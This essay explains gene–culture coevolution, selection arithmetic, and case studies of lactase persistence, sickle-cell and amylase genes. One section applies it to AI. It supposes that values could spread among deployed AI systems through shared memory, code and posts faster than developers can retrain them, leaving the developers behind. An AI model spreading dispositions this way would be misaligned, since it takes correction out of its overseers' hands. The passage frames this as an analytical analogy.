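# Gene–culture coevolution and the lag of genetic selection behind cultural change, with its application to AI retraining

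## Genes and culture as two systems of inheritance

Gene–culture coevolution is the process in which cultural practices change which genes natural selection favours, and genes change which practices people learn or benefit from. The idea starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. A child receives genes from two parents at conception, then spends years picking up a language, skills, tastes and rules from many more people. Since the 1970s, population geneticists and anthropologists have built mathematical models that follow both inheritances at once.

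A new crop or weapon can spread across a continent within a lifetime, while a gene that suits people to the new way of living usually takes hundreds of generations to become common. By then, the practice may have changed again. Genes have adapted to culture in some cases, the best known being dairying, but given this lag it is not obvious how.

### How selection changes the frequency of a gene

An allele is one of the versions of a gene or DNA site. People carry two copies of most genes, so a village of 500 people has 1,000 copies of each such gene. An allele's frequency is its share of those copies. Natural selection changes allele frequencies when carriers of one allele leave more surviving offspring than carriers of another. Frequencies also change by chance, which geneticists call drift, and through migration.

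The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage in surviving offspring that a variant gives its carriers each generation. With *s* = 0.05, carriers leave on average 105 surviving children for every 100 that other people leave. The simplest model credits the advantage to each copy of the allele separately. An allele at frequency *p* then moves in one generation to

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

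which means that the ratio of copies with the allele to copies without it grows by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation. Suppose the allele starts at 1 per cent and *s* is 0.05. One generation later it stands at about 1.05 per cent. It needs about 94 generations to reach half of all copies, and as many again to reach 99 per cent. With *s* = 0.01, the climb to one half takes about 460.

A generation is the average time between the birth of parents and the birth of their children. Feldman and Laland, in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory* (1996), treat 6,000 years as roughly 300 generations, or 20 years each. At that rate, even an allele with a steady and fairly large advantage takes almost 1,900 years (94 generations) to spread.

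### How culture passes from person to person

In *Culture Is Essential*, Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and other forms of social transmission. By this definition, culture consists mostly of beliefs, values and skills in people's heads, and tools and customs are its products.

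Their opening example is the higher murder rate in the American South, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attribute to inherited beliefs about honour. In one of their experiments, an accomplice bumped into some students and insulted them, and a very large football player then walked straight at each student down a narrow hall. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had. In a similar experiment, insulted Southerners also showed larger jumps in cortisol and testosterone, which suggests that what people learn from their elders can affect their hormones.

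Cultural information can pass from parent to child, as genes do. This is called vertical transmission. In oblique transmission, people learn from older people who are not their parents, such as teachers. In horizontal transmission, they learn from members of their own generation.

An allele gains a new carrier only when somebody is born, whereas horizontal transmission can spread a practice to anyone already alive, and that person can pass it on the next day. If every practitioner taught one new person a year, a practice that began with one inventor would have 1,024 practitioners after ten years and more than a million after twenty. Over the same twenty years, the allele described above would rise from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent. The figures for the practice are a rough upper estimate, because some people refuse to adopt it and eventually few are left to teach. But its rate of spread depends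 on how often people meet and how readily they copy, not on how long a child takes to grow up.

Oblique transmission can also be fast when one person teaches many. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* gives teachers and celebrities as examples of individuals who can drive rapid change. According to the same paper, similarity between friends may reflect horizontal transmission, in which they copy each other, or people's tendency to choose friends who are already like them. Studies that account for this choice still find some copying, but it is unclear how much of the similarity copying explains.

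How much people rely on each route seems to vary with age and way of life. In 1986 the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza published one of the first field studies to measure the routes, conducted among Aka foragers in the Central African Republic. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) recounts that they estimated learning from parents to be extremely important there. *The life history of learning* describes later work which found that the children of neighbouring small-scale farmers learned mainly from peers and other adults, and from a much younger age.

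Even among foragers, the evidence is more mixed than the Aka study suggests. *Where innovations flourish* cites observations of Hadza and BaYaka children, also African foragers, in which other children did about 75 per cent of the teaching, although adults were within sight or hearing more than half of the time. Both findings can be right, because counting teaching episodes does not show where a skill first came from.

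Feldman and Laland report fair agreement among modellers about how the rate of environmental change affects the value of social learning. If the environment never changes, social learning has no advantage over genes. If it changes very fast within a lifetime, parents' knowledge is out of date and children do better by trial and error. Learning from parents is an advantage in between, when the environment changes too fast for genes to follow but slowly enough that parents' knowledge is still useful to their children. Richerson and Boyd similarly argue that the human capacity for culture evolved because it could produce complex adaptations to changing environments faster than genes alone. If so, culture exists because it adapts faster than genes, and we should expect genes to lag behind it.

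### From the 1973 models to dual inheritance

Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, both then at Stanford, began the quantitative theory with two papers in 1973. Fogarty and colleagues, including Feldman, trace the work to public claims that genes determine intelligence. The two geneticists wanted to put the cultural part of a trait into equations.

In their first model, a child's trait depended on both a parent and the wider group, and they followed the trait's average and spread over time. How much people differed depended on the balance between these two influences. Their second model combined genes with parental teaching to calculate how closely relatives should resemble each other, which bore directly on the debate about intelligence. A mother who passes on both her genes and her habits will have children like her for two reasons, and no one can tell from the resemblance alone how much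 each contributed.

Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson used the name "gene-culture coevolution" for something rather different. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection, had written in *On Human Nature* (1978) that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He allowed that the leash was very long, but thought values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. He and Lumsden then proposed a mechanism in which genes produce "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in what people notice, remember and feel, which influence the customs people adopt. Some customs help their followers to survive and have children, so the genes behind the biases that favour those customs become more common over many generations.

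Their favourite example was incest. Children may be born with a tendency not to develop sexual feelings for people they grow up with. In small ancestral societies those people were mostly kin, so anyone with the tendency would have been less likely to have children with birth defects, and most cultures would have ended up discouraging incest.

A reviewer of Lumsden and Wilson's popular book *Promethean Fire* in The New York Review of Books accepted biases of this sort but argued that they settle very little. Babies prefer sugar to water, and people everywhere divide the spectrum into four basic colours, but neither fact determines any institution. Lumsden and Wilson also wanted genes to help explain why cultures differ. The reviewer objected that societies rise, decay and change their beliefs within a few hundred years or even a few generations, and that natural selection is too slow to have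 much part in that.

Lumsden and Wilson answered that feedback from culture speeds up genetic change. In a letter to the same magazine about their earlier book, they claimed that the theory could already account for "a great deal of the differences between cultures". The reviewer replied to such claims that a model shows what could happen, not what did. The reviewer had the stronger argument here, since Lumsden and Wilson conceded that the castes of India, after two thousand years of separation, appear to differ only slightly in blood type and other measurable traits. The objection does not refute the milder leash claim that biases common to all people make some customs easier to learn than others.

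In Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston questions Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash. If customs change quickly, a gene that suits its carrier to one set of customs would soon be a handicap, so selection should favour the ability to learn whatever culture one is born into. Rolston grants that people are born with some dispositions, such as a fear of snakes. But if genes mainly provide an ability to learn, they do not steer culture in any particular direction. Richerson replied to Wilson that there is a pretty big dog on the other end of the leash, according to ProSocial World's *a socio cultural anthropologist makes dual inheritance theory come to life*.

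The ecologist Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd published their first paper on the subject in 1976, according to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*. They thought it was too early to say whether genetic and cultural evolution were in conflict, as sociobiologists tended to assume, and set out to build the simplest models that would show how the two interact. Their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) gave the field its other name, dual inheritance theory.

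It also brought in more psychology. People improve on what they have learned by trial and error and pass on the improved version. They also copy selectively, for instance by following the majority. Neither process has a counterpart in genes, and both can spread a custom whether or not it helps anyone raise more children. On this point the theory differs from that of Lumsden and Wilson, whose work Feldman and Laland place in the sociobiological tradition and warn against confusing with their own.

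The anthropologist William Durham published another book on the subject in 1991. In the preprint of *Not by Selection Alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues say that his book and Boyd and Richerson's concentrated on selection and gave less attention to drift and migration than Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had.

### One-way influence and coevolution proper

In much of what is called gene–culture coevolution, the influence runs one way. A cultural practice changes the conditions of life, and selection then favours different alleles. Coevolution in the strict sense also requires an effect in return. In *Not by Selection Alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) start from the ecologist Daniel Janzen's definition, in which a trait in one population changes in response to a trait in another, and the second trait then changes in response to the first. They observe that researchers studying genes and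 culture have often relaxed the requirement of a return effect.

Genes can in turn affect culture in two ways. They may change what people are inclined to learn, as with Lumsden and Wilson's rules, or how much people benefit from a practice. Dairying may be an example of the second, if the spread of the ability to digest milk made dairy herds more worth keeping.

Yam farming in West Africa shows how hard it can be to distinguish coevolution from a one-way influence of culture on genes. Farmers there cut clearings in the forest, water collects in the clearings, mosquitoes breed in it, and malaria becomes more common. The sickle-cell allele protects against malaria in people who carry one copy but causes severe anaemia in those with two, and it is therefore more frequent among the yam growers than among neighbours who grow other crops. In *Gene-Culture Coevolution*, Kendal raises the possibility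 that the allele also influenced farming, because yams appear to contain substances that counter the sickling of blood cells, and a population with many carriers may therefore have had a further reason to grow them. If so, this is a case of coevolution, since genes and culture each influenced the other.

A model of sex ratios illustrates the difference between the two kinds of process. Jochen Kumm, Laland and Feldman asked what happens to alleles that shift the chance of conceiving a boy when parents have learned to prefer sons and act on that preference through neglect, abortion or infanticide against daughters. Models in this field follow each combination of genotype and cultural trait, called a phenogenotype, from one generation to the next. Three genotypes and two attitudes, for example, make six phenogenotypes.

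The genetic effect of preferring sons depended on how parents acted on the preference. When parents raised the proportion of sons regardless of their children's natural sex ratio, and had more children to replace lost daughters, alleles for conceiving girls spread because some of the surplus sons never found mates. Alleles for conceiving boys spread when parents aimed for a fixed proportion of sons and did not replace lost daughters, because families with those alleles lost fewer daughters.

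The speed varied just as widely. In one run, the preference could become more or less common. Preference and allele rose and fell in long swings, and the population took several thousand generations to settle. In another run, every parent held the preference throughout, and the allele frequencies changed substantially within a handful of generations. The runs also had different starting values, so the feedback between preference and allele can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. Selection in the model can also be very strong. Feldman and Laland calculate that parents who insist on three sons for every daughter, and don't have more children to replace the girls they lose, have two-thirds as many surviving children as impartial parents.

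Culture can also weaken selection. Kendal points to medicine, which can shield people from the effects of an allele that would otherwise have left them with fewer children. Culture therefore does not always speed up genetic change. Selection keeps a steady direction when nearly everyone follows a practice for centuries, but if the practice comes and goes, an allele may spread only partway through the population.

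### The terms of the comparison with AI

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. In training, the developer runs the model on examples or tasks and adjusts the weights to make the responses the developer prefers more likely. Deployment is the release of the model into use, when many copies run at once, usually with fixed weights. An outer optimizer is the slower process that shapes a learner from outside, such as natural selection for brains or developers' training for AI models. Retraining is any further training by the developer that changes the weights, while a rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version without new training. Shared context is text that multiple running systems can read and write, such as memory files, codebases, message boards and web posts. Deployment-time spread is the passing of a disposition from one running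 system to another through shared context, with no change to any system's weights, and is the counterpart of horizontal transmission among people.

Values might spread among deployed systems in this way faster than developers retrain those systems, leaving developers as far behind as natural selection has fallen behind human culture. The outcome would also depend on whether late retraining removed such a value or built it into the weights.

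## Lactase persistence: a gene that followed dairying

Lactose is the main sugar in milk. Babies digest it with lactase, an enzyme in the small intestine that splits it into two simpler sugars, glucose and galactose, which the gut can absorb. Most people, like other mammals, make much less lactase after weaning. If an adult who makes little lactase drinks a lot of fresh milk, undigested lactose reaches the large intestine, where it draws in water and feeds bacteria. This causes wind, pain and sometimes diarrhoea, although Stock and Wells (2023) note in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* that such adults can drink modest amounts without trouble.

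Some people keep making lactase throughout their lives, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europeans it usually comes from a single-letter change in DNA, from C to T, about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene, *LCT*. Geneticists call the changed version -13910\*T. It lies inside a neighbouring gene, *MCM6*, but laboratory experiments indicate that it acts on the promoter of *LCT*, the stretch of DNA where cells begin to read that gene.

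Lactase persistence is a dominant trait, meaning that one copy of the variant is enough to produce it, so the share of people who are lactase persistent is always higher than the frequency of the variant. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) gives the variant's frequency as 73 to 95 per cent in the British Isles and Scandinavia, 56 to 67 per cent in central and western Europe, and 6 to 36 per cent in the south and east. The share of people who are lactase persistent is 89 to 96 per cent in the British Isles and Scandinavia and 15 to 54 per cent in the south and east.

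Some herding peoples outside Europe have the trait without the European variant. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014) lists one other variant in Arab populations and three in African ones, all within a few hundred letters of the European site. Chance alone is unlikely to have made several different mutations common in the same short stretch of DNA, and among peoples who keep milk animals. This is probably the best evidence that milk played a part in their spread. The match between dairying and the trait is imperfect, since Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy food but lack the trait, as *Precision nutrition across climates* notes.

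### Milk first, the variant later

People in the Near East domesticated cattle, sheep and goats about 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists can date the start of milking from the ages at which herders slaughtered their animals and from traces of milk in broken pots. Itan and colleagues cite milk fats in pots from western Turkey about 8,500 years ago, milk proteins in vessels from Romania and Hungary 7,900 to 7,450 years ago, and milk fats in England about 6,100 years ago, when farming first arrived there.

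A cultural practice can spread within a lifetime, but dairying took about 2,400 years to get from Turkey to England. Migrating farming families carried it for much of the way. This slow spread gave the variant more time to catch up.

Milk traces in a pot show that somebody processed milk in it, but they don't show whether anybody drank the milk fresh. Early farmers probably made a good deal of cheese and yogurt, which contain less lactose than fresh milk. The earliest direct evidence of milk drinking that Stock and Wells cite is whey protein in the hardened plaque on teeth from northern Europe, about 5,000 years old. Whey is the part of the milk that cheesemakers drain off, and it contains most of the lactose.

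Before much ancient DNA was available, researchers had to reconstruct the variant's history from living people. Itan and colleagues built the best-known reconstruction, a computer simulation of Europe and western Asia with three kinds of community: hunter-gatherers, farmers who did not milk their animals, and farmers who did. People moved and intermarried, and some changed their way of life. The variant gave an advantage only to dairy farmers. The researchers ran the simulation many times with different settings and kept the 0.5 per cent of runs that best matched the variant's present frequency at 12 places and the date when farming reached 11 places.

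In those runs, selection began about 7,400 years ago (plausible range 6,300 to 8,700) somewhere between the central Balkans and central Europe. The best estimate of the selection coefficient was 0.095 (range 0.052 to 0.159), a very large advantage for a human gene. But the simulation held that advantage constant for all 360 generations, and the starting date depended heavily on when dairy farmers reached the place where selection began. The fitted data also didn't include the variant's frequency at any time between the start of selection and the present.

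Ancient DNA has since filled in part of that gap, and the variant became common much later than expected from a constant advantage of 9.5 per cent. Krüttli and colleagues collected the early results in a table. Geneticists found no copies of the variant in eight people from eastern Europe who lived around 5500 to 5000 BC, seven from Spain around 5000 BC, or 26 from France around 3000 BC. The earliest carriers in the table are seven of 26 people from a Basque population of 3000 to 2500 BC and one of ten Scandinavians who lived some centuries later.

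The Basque figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. Five of the seven carriers had two copies of the variant and two had one, whereas random mating at that frequency would produce about nine people with one copy and one or two with two. Old DNA is so damaged that a test can miss one of a person's two copies of the gene, which might explain some of the discrepancy. Or the sample may have mixed two communities that seldom intermarried.

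Krüttli and colleagues sampled teeth from 36 people buried between about AD 950 and 1200 at Dalheim, a medieval village in western Germany, and got usable results for 18. Five had no copy of the T variant, eight had one and five had two, so the variant made up half of all copies of the gene. Seventy-two per cent of the people were lactase persistent, about the same as in Germany and Austria today. Two of the four laboratory analysts carried two copies themselves, so the team compared the samples with the analysts' DNA to exclude contamination. With only 36 gene copies from 18 people, chance could easily put the estimate of the variant's frequency 15 percentage points off in either direction. The variant was already common before the Black Death, so the plague is unlikely to have had much to do with its rise in that region.

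Samples of this size reveal little about the period in between. Le, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, used DNA from 1,291 people who lived between 13,000 and 1,000 years ago. A variant can become common just because carriers move in, so they first estimated how much of each population's ancestry came from earlier ones. They modelled Europeans of about 2,000 years ago, most of them from Britain, as 85 per cent descended from Bronze Age Europeans and 15 per cent from earlier farmers. If the variant had a frequency of, say, 3 per cent in the first group and zero in the second, mixing alone would leave it at about 2.6 per cent. Of all the sites they examined for this period, the one near *LCT* deviated most from the frequency expected from mixing alone.

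According to Le and colleagues, the variant reached central and western Europe in the Bronze Age, was still at a few per cent when that period ended, and became the majority version in northern Europe only in what they call the Historical period. Their Bronze Age sample dates on average to 4,000 years ago and their Historical sample to 2,000 years ago. The two samples come from somewhat different places, so these dates are only a rough guide to the speed of the change.

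In *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, Irving-Pease and colleagues (2024) estimated that -13910\*T began to become more common about 6,000 years ago. They also traced the variant through the separate lines of ancestry of modern Europeans. Most of the signal of selection came from DNA inherited from the hunter-gatherers of eastern Europe and the Caucasus, which is hard to reconcile with a spread that began among the first dairy farmers of the Balkans. Most of the other significant variants in the same stretch of DNA began to rise even earlier than -13910\*T, so selection there may at first have acted on something other than milk digestion.

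Ancient DNA has more or less settled that dairying came before lactase persistence, at least in Europe. The early farmers who left traces of milk in their pots almost all lacked the lactase persistence variant. Some researchers had proposed that persistence first became common in certain populations by chance, and that only those populations took up dairying.

It is plausible that the variant then encouraged more dairying, which would make this coevolution in the strict sense, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that dairying changed the genes. Stock and Wells find that countries where more adults can digest lactose produce more milk per head. Across 86 countries, differences in one account for about 42 per cent of the differences in the other. But the same pattern would appear even if the variant had no effect on dairying. The simulation by Itan and colleagues does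 not test for such an effect, because it assumed that communities converted to dairying more readily where dairy farmers were already numerous, not where more people carried the variant.

### How long the spread should take

In the simple model of selection, where each copy counts separately, the odds of a favoured variant (copies with it against copies without) grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. A variant at 0.1 per cent has odds of 1 to 999. To reach 50 per cent, where the odds are even, the ratio must grow 999-fold. The number of generations, *n*, that this takes is therefore the solution of

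(1 + s)ⁿ = 999, or n = ln 999 / ln(1 + s)

With *s* = 0.02, this gives about 350 generations, or 9,800 years at 28 years per generation. With *s* = 0.05, it gives about 140 generations, or a little under 4,000 years.

Lactase persistence doesn't quite follow this model, because a second copy of the variant adds nothing. Suppose that people with one or two copies both have the full advantage *s*, and that people mate at random. If *p* is the variant's frequency, the odds now grow each generation by a factor of

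(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

While the variant is rare, *p* is close to zero and this is almost equal to 1 + *s*. Nearly everyone who has the variant has only one copy, so nearly every copy makes a difference to its carrier. As *p* rises, more copies end up in people who already have one, and growth slows. The table compares the two models for the rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

| Selection coefficient | Each copy counts | One copy is enough |
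|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 generations (9,800 years) | 400 generations (11,200 years) |
| 0.05 | 140 generations (4,000 years) | 160 generations (4,500 years) |
| 0.095 | 76 generations (2,100 years) | 87 generations (2,400 years) |

Dominance therefore makes little difference until the variant reaches 50 per cent, but greatly slows its spread after that. At 50 per cent, three quarters of people are already lactase persistent, and half of the remaining C copies are in people who also have a T and digest milk well. Selection can't remove those copies, and their share of all C copies grows as the variant spreads, reaching nine tenths when the variant is at 90 per cent. With *s* = 0.05, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 94 generations if each copy adds to the advantage and more than 2,000 if one copy gives the full advantage. This may partly explain why the variant at Dalheim had already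 reached roughly its present frequency by AD 1200, though 800 years is only about 29 generations and a sample of 18 people would not reveal a small change.

If people had needed two copies to digest milk, the variant would hardly have spread. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent, only one person in a million has two copies. With *s* = 0.02, the variant would then have taken about 50,000 generations, or over a million years, to reach 50 per cent.

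Published estimates of *s* for this variant vary widely, partly because they apply to different groups. Itan and colleagues' estimate of 0.095 applies only to dairy farmers, while Irving-Pease and colleagues estimate 0.0194 across all lines of ancestry. If the simple formula applies to that lower value, 6,000 years of selection would raise a variant from 0.1 per cent to only about 6 per cent. The variant must therefore have been more common than 0.1 per cent when the rise began, or its advantage must have been well above average in northern Europe, where the variant is now most frequent.

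*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It uses DNA from 15,836 ancient and 6,438 modern people to test whether the date at which people lived helps predict each variant's frequency once their ancestry is known. *LCT* is among several hundred places in the genome where the estimated probability of selection is above 99 per cent. Outside a cluster of immune genes, the selection coefficients at these places range from 0.0043 to 0.043. The coefficient for lactase should therefore be at most 0.043, less than half the estimate of Itan and colleagues.

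Even that comparison needs adjusting, because Akbari and colleagues measure time in units of two generations, so the odds grow by about *s*/2 each generation instead of *s*. With their coefficient of 0.02, the odds grow by 1 per cent per generation, and the climb from 0.1 to 50 per cent takes about 690 generations. Their model also assumes a single constant advantage across all of western Eurasia, including places where few people drank fresh milk, so it makes sense that their estimate is lower than one for dairy farmers alone.

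The rise that Le and colleagues describe gives another estimate of *s*. If the variant went from 5 to 50 per cent in northern Europe over 2,000 to 3,000 years (71 to 107 generations), and one copy is enough to confer the advantage, the selection coefficient was between about 0.04 and 0.06. This estimate is rough, and the 5 per cent is a guess at what "a few percent" means. But it suggests that the advantage in the north was strong while the variant was becoming common, though not as strong as the simulation implied.

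### Why digesting milk was worth so much

It is not obvious how the ability to drink milk could give people 5 per cent more surviving children, generation after generation.

The simplest explanation is that milk provided more food. Krüttli and colleagues estimate that a prehistoric cow gave 400 to 600 kilograms of milk in a season and that her calf needed 250 to 350. The remaining 150 to 250 kilograms had almost as many calories as the meat of the whole cow, and the herder could get that much again the next year. Stock and Wells think the extra energy and protein also made people grow faster and larger, which let women have children earlier or gave them wider birth canals and safer deliveries. They report that people in central and northern Europe became taller at about the time the variant spread there.

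Stock and Wells's evidence from living people is weaker. Across countries, average height correlates with the share of adults who can digest lactose, but it correlates more closely with milk consumption, and both probably reflect wealth and health care, as they acknowledge. The timing is also a problem, because if milk was always such a valuable food, selection should have strongly favoured the variant from the day people began to drink it. People without the variant could also get most of milk's calories from cheese.

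A second explanation is that milk supplies calcium. The body needs vitamin D to absorb calcium, and the skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, which is scarce in northern winters. Children who get too little of either can develop rickets, which softens the bones. Rickets can deform a girl's pelvis, and she or her baby may later die in childbirth as a result. Diet can therefore directly affect how many surviving children a woman has. This explanation would also account for why the variant is most common in the north.

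Itan and colleagues simulated the variant's spread without giving it any additional advantage in the north, and their best runs still produced a high frequency there. Those runs tended to produce frequencies that were slightly too high in the north and slightly too low in the south. A variant carried by an expanding population can end up most common far from where it started, so a northern peak is not by itself evidence that low sunlight favored the variant. Vitamin D also can't explain lactase persistence in Arabia or in the Kenyan and Ethiopian highlands, where there is plenty of sun. It could still have mattered in Europe, since the advantage may have differed between regions.

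The third explanation, which the chemist Richard Evershed and colleagues suggested in 2022, is that selection may have favoured the ability to digest lactose only when food was scarce. As Le and colleagues summarise that work, Europeans were using milk long before selection on the variant began, and the variant has no consistent association with better health or fitness in people alive today. Both findings count against a steady benefit from milk.

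In an ordinary year, a farmer who could not digest lactose ate bread and cheese, drank little fresh milk and came to no harm. When the harvest failed, milk might be almost the only food left, and diarrhoea is far more dangerous to someone who is already starving. Infection could also make diarrhoea more dangerous, because a sick person is short of both fluid and energy. Stock and Wells say recent research points to either famine or exposure to disease, and note that fighting an infection also uses a lot of energy. They add that lactase persistence is found mostly in the far north, at high altitude or in places prone to drought, all places where crops often fail.

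The modern health data are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. People in rich countries today seldom starve, but they also seldom depend on milk for calories or vitamin D, so any of these benefits could have disappeared by now. The data do count against the idea that milk is good for adults who can digest it, whatever else they eat.

Le and colleagues replied with evidence from other genes. During the period when the lactase variant rose fastest, they detected selection at *DHCR7*, which affects how much vitamin D the skin can make, at *SH2B3*, which other researchers have linked to vitamin D, and at *SLC45A2*, a gene for light skin. They think people in the north were adapting to a shortage of vitamin D and calcium in several ways at once, including by drinking milk.

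Akbari and colleagues' much larger sample supports part of this, since they also find that selection favoured a variant near *DHCR7* that raises vitamin D levels. But the argument that milk belongs to the set rests on timing, which matches only loosely. The light-skin variant was already rising strongly in the Bronze Age, before the lactase variant became common. *SH2B3* also affects the immune response to bacteria, so selection on it fits the infection hypothesis just as well. Le and colleagues say only that their results "may suggest an alternative".

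Scarcity seems the best explanation overall because it covers Africa and Arabia as well as Europe and doesn't require milk to have been equally valuable at all times. It doesn't exclude the others, since a hungry child in a Scandinavian winter might have needed the calories, calcium and clean fluid at once, and the genetic data can't separate their effects.

### The delay and the spread

Roughly 5,500 years passed between the first milk in central European pots and the time when the variant had become the majority version further north. Selection may have needed only part of that time. It may not have been strong at first, either because the variant had not yet reached the region or because it did not yet bring much advantage.

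Le and colleagues point out that selection for the lactase persistence variant may have been even stronger between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, when it went from very rare to several per cent, than in the Historical period, when the rise was easy to see. They therefore warn against dating the start of strong selection to the Bronze Age or later, when the frequency visibly takes off. Growth from 0.01 to 3 per cent multiplies the variant's odds about 300 times, compared with less than 50 times for growth from 3 to 60 per cent. At a constant advantage, the earlier growth takes longer, but it barely shows on a graph of frequency against time. Ancient DNA can easily miss it too, because when a variant stands at 3 per cent, a sample of ten people has a better than even chance of containing no copy.

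Running the calculation backwards gives an estimate of the delay still unexplained. A variant that rose from 5 per cent 4,000 years ago to 50 per cent 2,000 years ago requires *s* of about 0.056. If the advantage had always been that large, the variant would have stood at 0.1 per cent about 6,000 years ago, close to where Irving-Pease and colleagues place the beginning of the rise. If the climb from 5 to 50 per cent took 3,000 years instead, the advantage was smaller and the variant would have stood at 0.1 per cent about 7,100 years ago. Milk appears in pots from Romania and Hungary between 7,900 and 7,450 years ago. The unexplained delay is therefore between a few centuries and 2,000 years, and the rest of the lag behind dairying is the slow early part of an ordinary spread. If the variant started from one copy in 10,000, there may have been almost no unexplained delay.

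This calculation assumes a constant advantage, but under the scarcity hypothesis the advantage varied. If selection acted only in famines or epidemics, the variant might have drifted at a low frequency for thousands of years and then risen quickly once such crises became more frequent. Migration also complicates the calculation. About half the ancestry of Bronze Age Europeans came from herders of the eastern steppe, so the people who first milked cows in a region were often not the main ancestors of those who later carried the variant there. The visible part of the spread is better established than its starting date. It took some 70 to 100 generations in northern Europe, even though the variant gave an advantage of about 5 per cent and one copy was enough to provide it.

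## Other genes that changed with cultural practices

Many researchers think cultural practices have commonly led to genetic change, with lactase persistence as one example. Feldman and Laland argue that culture can produce unusually strong selection because it spreads quickly and makes people behave alike. Once nearly everyone in a region farms, nearly every child there grows up with the same new diet and diseases, so an allele that helps with them has an advantage in almost every family. If parents keep teaching the practice to their children, selection can continue in the same direction for thousands of years. Kasser and colleagues add that cultural changes such as farming greatly increased the human population. Chance has less effect on allele frequencies in a large population, so selection can act on even a small advantage.

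In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues claimed that human adaptation had accelerated. Every child carries a few dozen new mutations, so a population of ten million produces a thousand times as many mutations as a population of ten thousand, including the rare useful ones. New ways of living also changed which mutations were useful. The geneticist David Reich's group at Harvard has since looked for widespread recent selection in ancient DNA, in the study by Akbari and colleagues.

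Both arguments are about the genome as a whole. Whether culture was the cause is easier to judge one gene at a time.

### Yam clearings and the sickle-cell allele

Yam farming may have made the sickle-cell allele more common in West Africa because farmers cleared forest, which increased malaria. The evidence comes from comparing neighbouring peoples. Feldman and Laland report that among yam growers, the allele is more frequent where there is more standing water. Otherwise identical populations that don't grow yams show no such correlation, which suggests that the clearings matter and not just the rain.

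Unlike the lactase variant, this allele can never take over, because people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose that people with no copy leave a fraction *t* fewer surviving children than people with one, because of malaria, and that people with two copies leave none. If the allele's frequency is *p* and people mate at random, a sickle-cell copy is lost whenever the person's other copy is also sickle-cell, which happens with probability *p*. An ordinary copy suffers the loss *t* whenever the other copy is also ordinary, with probability 1 − *p*. The frequency stops changing when the two losses are equal:

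p = t(1 − p), or p = t / (1 + t)

With *t* = 0.1, the allele settles at about 9 per cent. If clearings doubled the toll of malaria to 0.2, it would settle at about 17 per cent. The allele also spreads quickly by genetic standards. With *t* = 0.1, it takes about 45 generations, or a little over 1,200 years, to rise from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

The allele's protection against malaria is among the best-established findings in human genetics. The role of yam farming is less certain, because neighbouring peoples can differ in more than their crops and the comparison doesn't date the change. The allele is also common in malarial regions where nobody grows yams, so yam farming can at most have raised the frequency of an allele that malaria would have maintained anyway.

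### Starch and extra copies of the amylase genes

Amylase is the enzyme that breaks starch into sugars. People make one form in saliva, from the gene *AMY1*, and others in the pancreas, from *AMY2A* and *AMY2B*. People vary in how many copies of these genes they have, and extra copies of *AMY1* generally mean more amylase in the saliva. In 2007 George Perry and colleagues found that peoples with starchy traditional diets have more *AMY1* copies on average than peoples who eat little starch. This looked like another case of genetic adaptation to diet, similar to lactase but involving starch instead of milk.

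Two studies published in 2024 revised the dates of the *AMY1* duplications. Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues worked out the exact arrangement of the amylase genes in 98 living people and found 30 versions (*Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*, 2024). A common version with three *AMY1* copies may be as much as 800,000 years old. The first duplications are therefore far older than farming, and possibly older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. The review *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health* dates the original duplication to between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago.

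Farming may have made extra copies of the amylase gene more common, though the copies existed before farming began. In *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, Bolognini and colleagues compared about 5,600 living and ancient people and found more copies in farming populations than in those that live by fishing, hunting or herding. They also found from 533 ancient genomes that versions of the locus with extra copies spread rapidly in western Eurasia over the past 12,000 years. Yilmaz and colleagues date a possible adaptive increase in copies among European farmers to the past 4,000 years.

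Once a chromosome has several similar genes side by side, they can misalign when egg and sperm cells form, so that one cell gets an extra copy and another loses one. Bolognini and colleagues estimate that *AMY1* and *AMY2A* can gain or lose copies at more than 10,000 times the rate at which a single DNA letter changes. A given letter changes about once in 80 million transmissions from parent to child, so at 10,000 times that rate the number of copies would change about once in 8,000. That is often enough for a large village to produce new versions every few generations. The high rate may also explain why earlier researchers found little sign of recent selection on these genes. Researchers usually identify a favoured gene by the unusual DNA around it, but nearly identical amylase versions have arisen repeatedly with different DNA around them.

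Existing genetic variation shortens the delay between a practice and the genetic response. With *s* = 0.02, a gene version that starts at 10 per cent needs about 110 generations to make up half of all copies, compared with 350 from a start of 0.1 per cent. In University at Buffalo's *Why do we love carbs?* (2024), Omer Gokcumen, who co-led the work by Yilmaz and colleagues, similarly describes the early duplications as the groundwork for later adaptation to starch.

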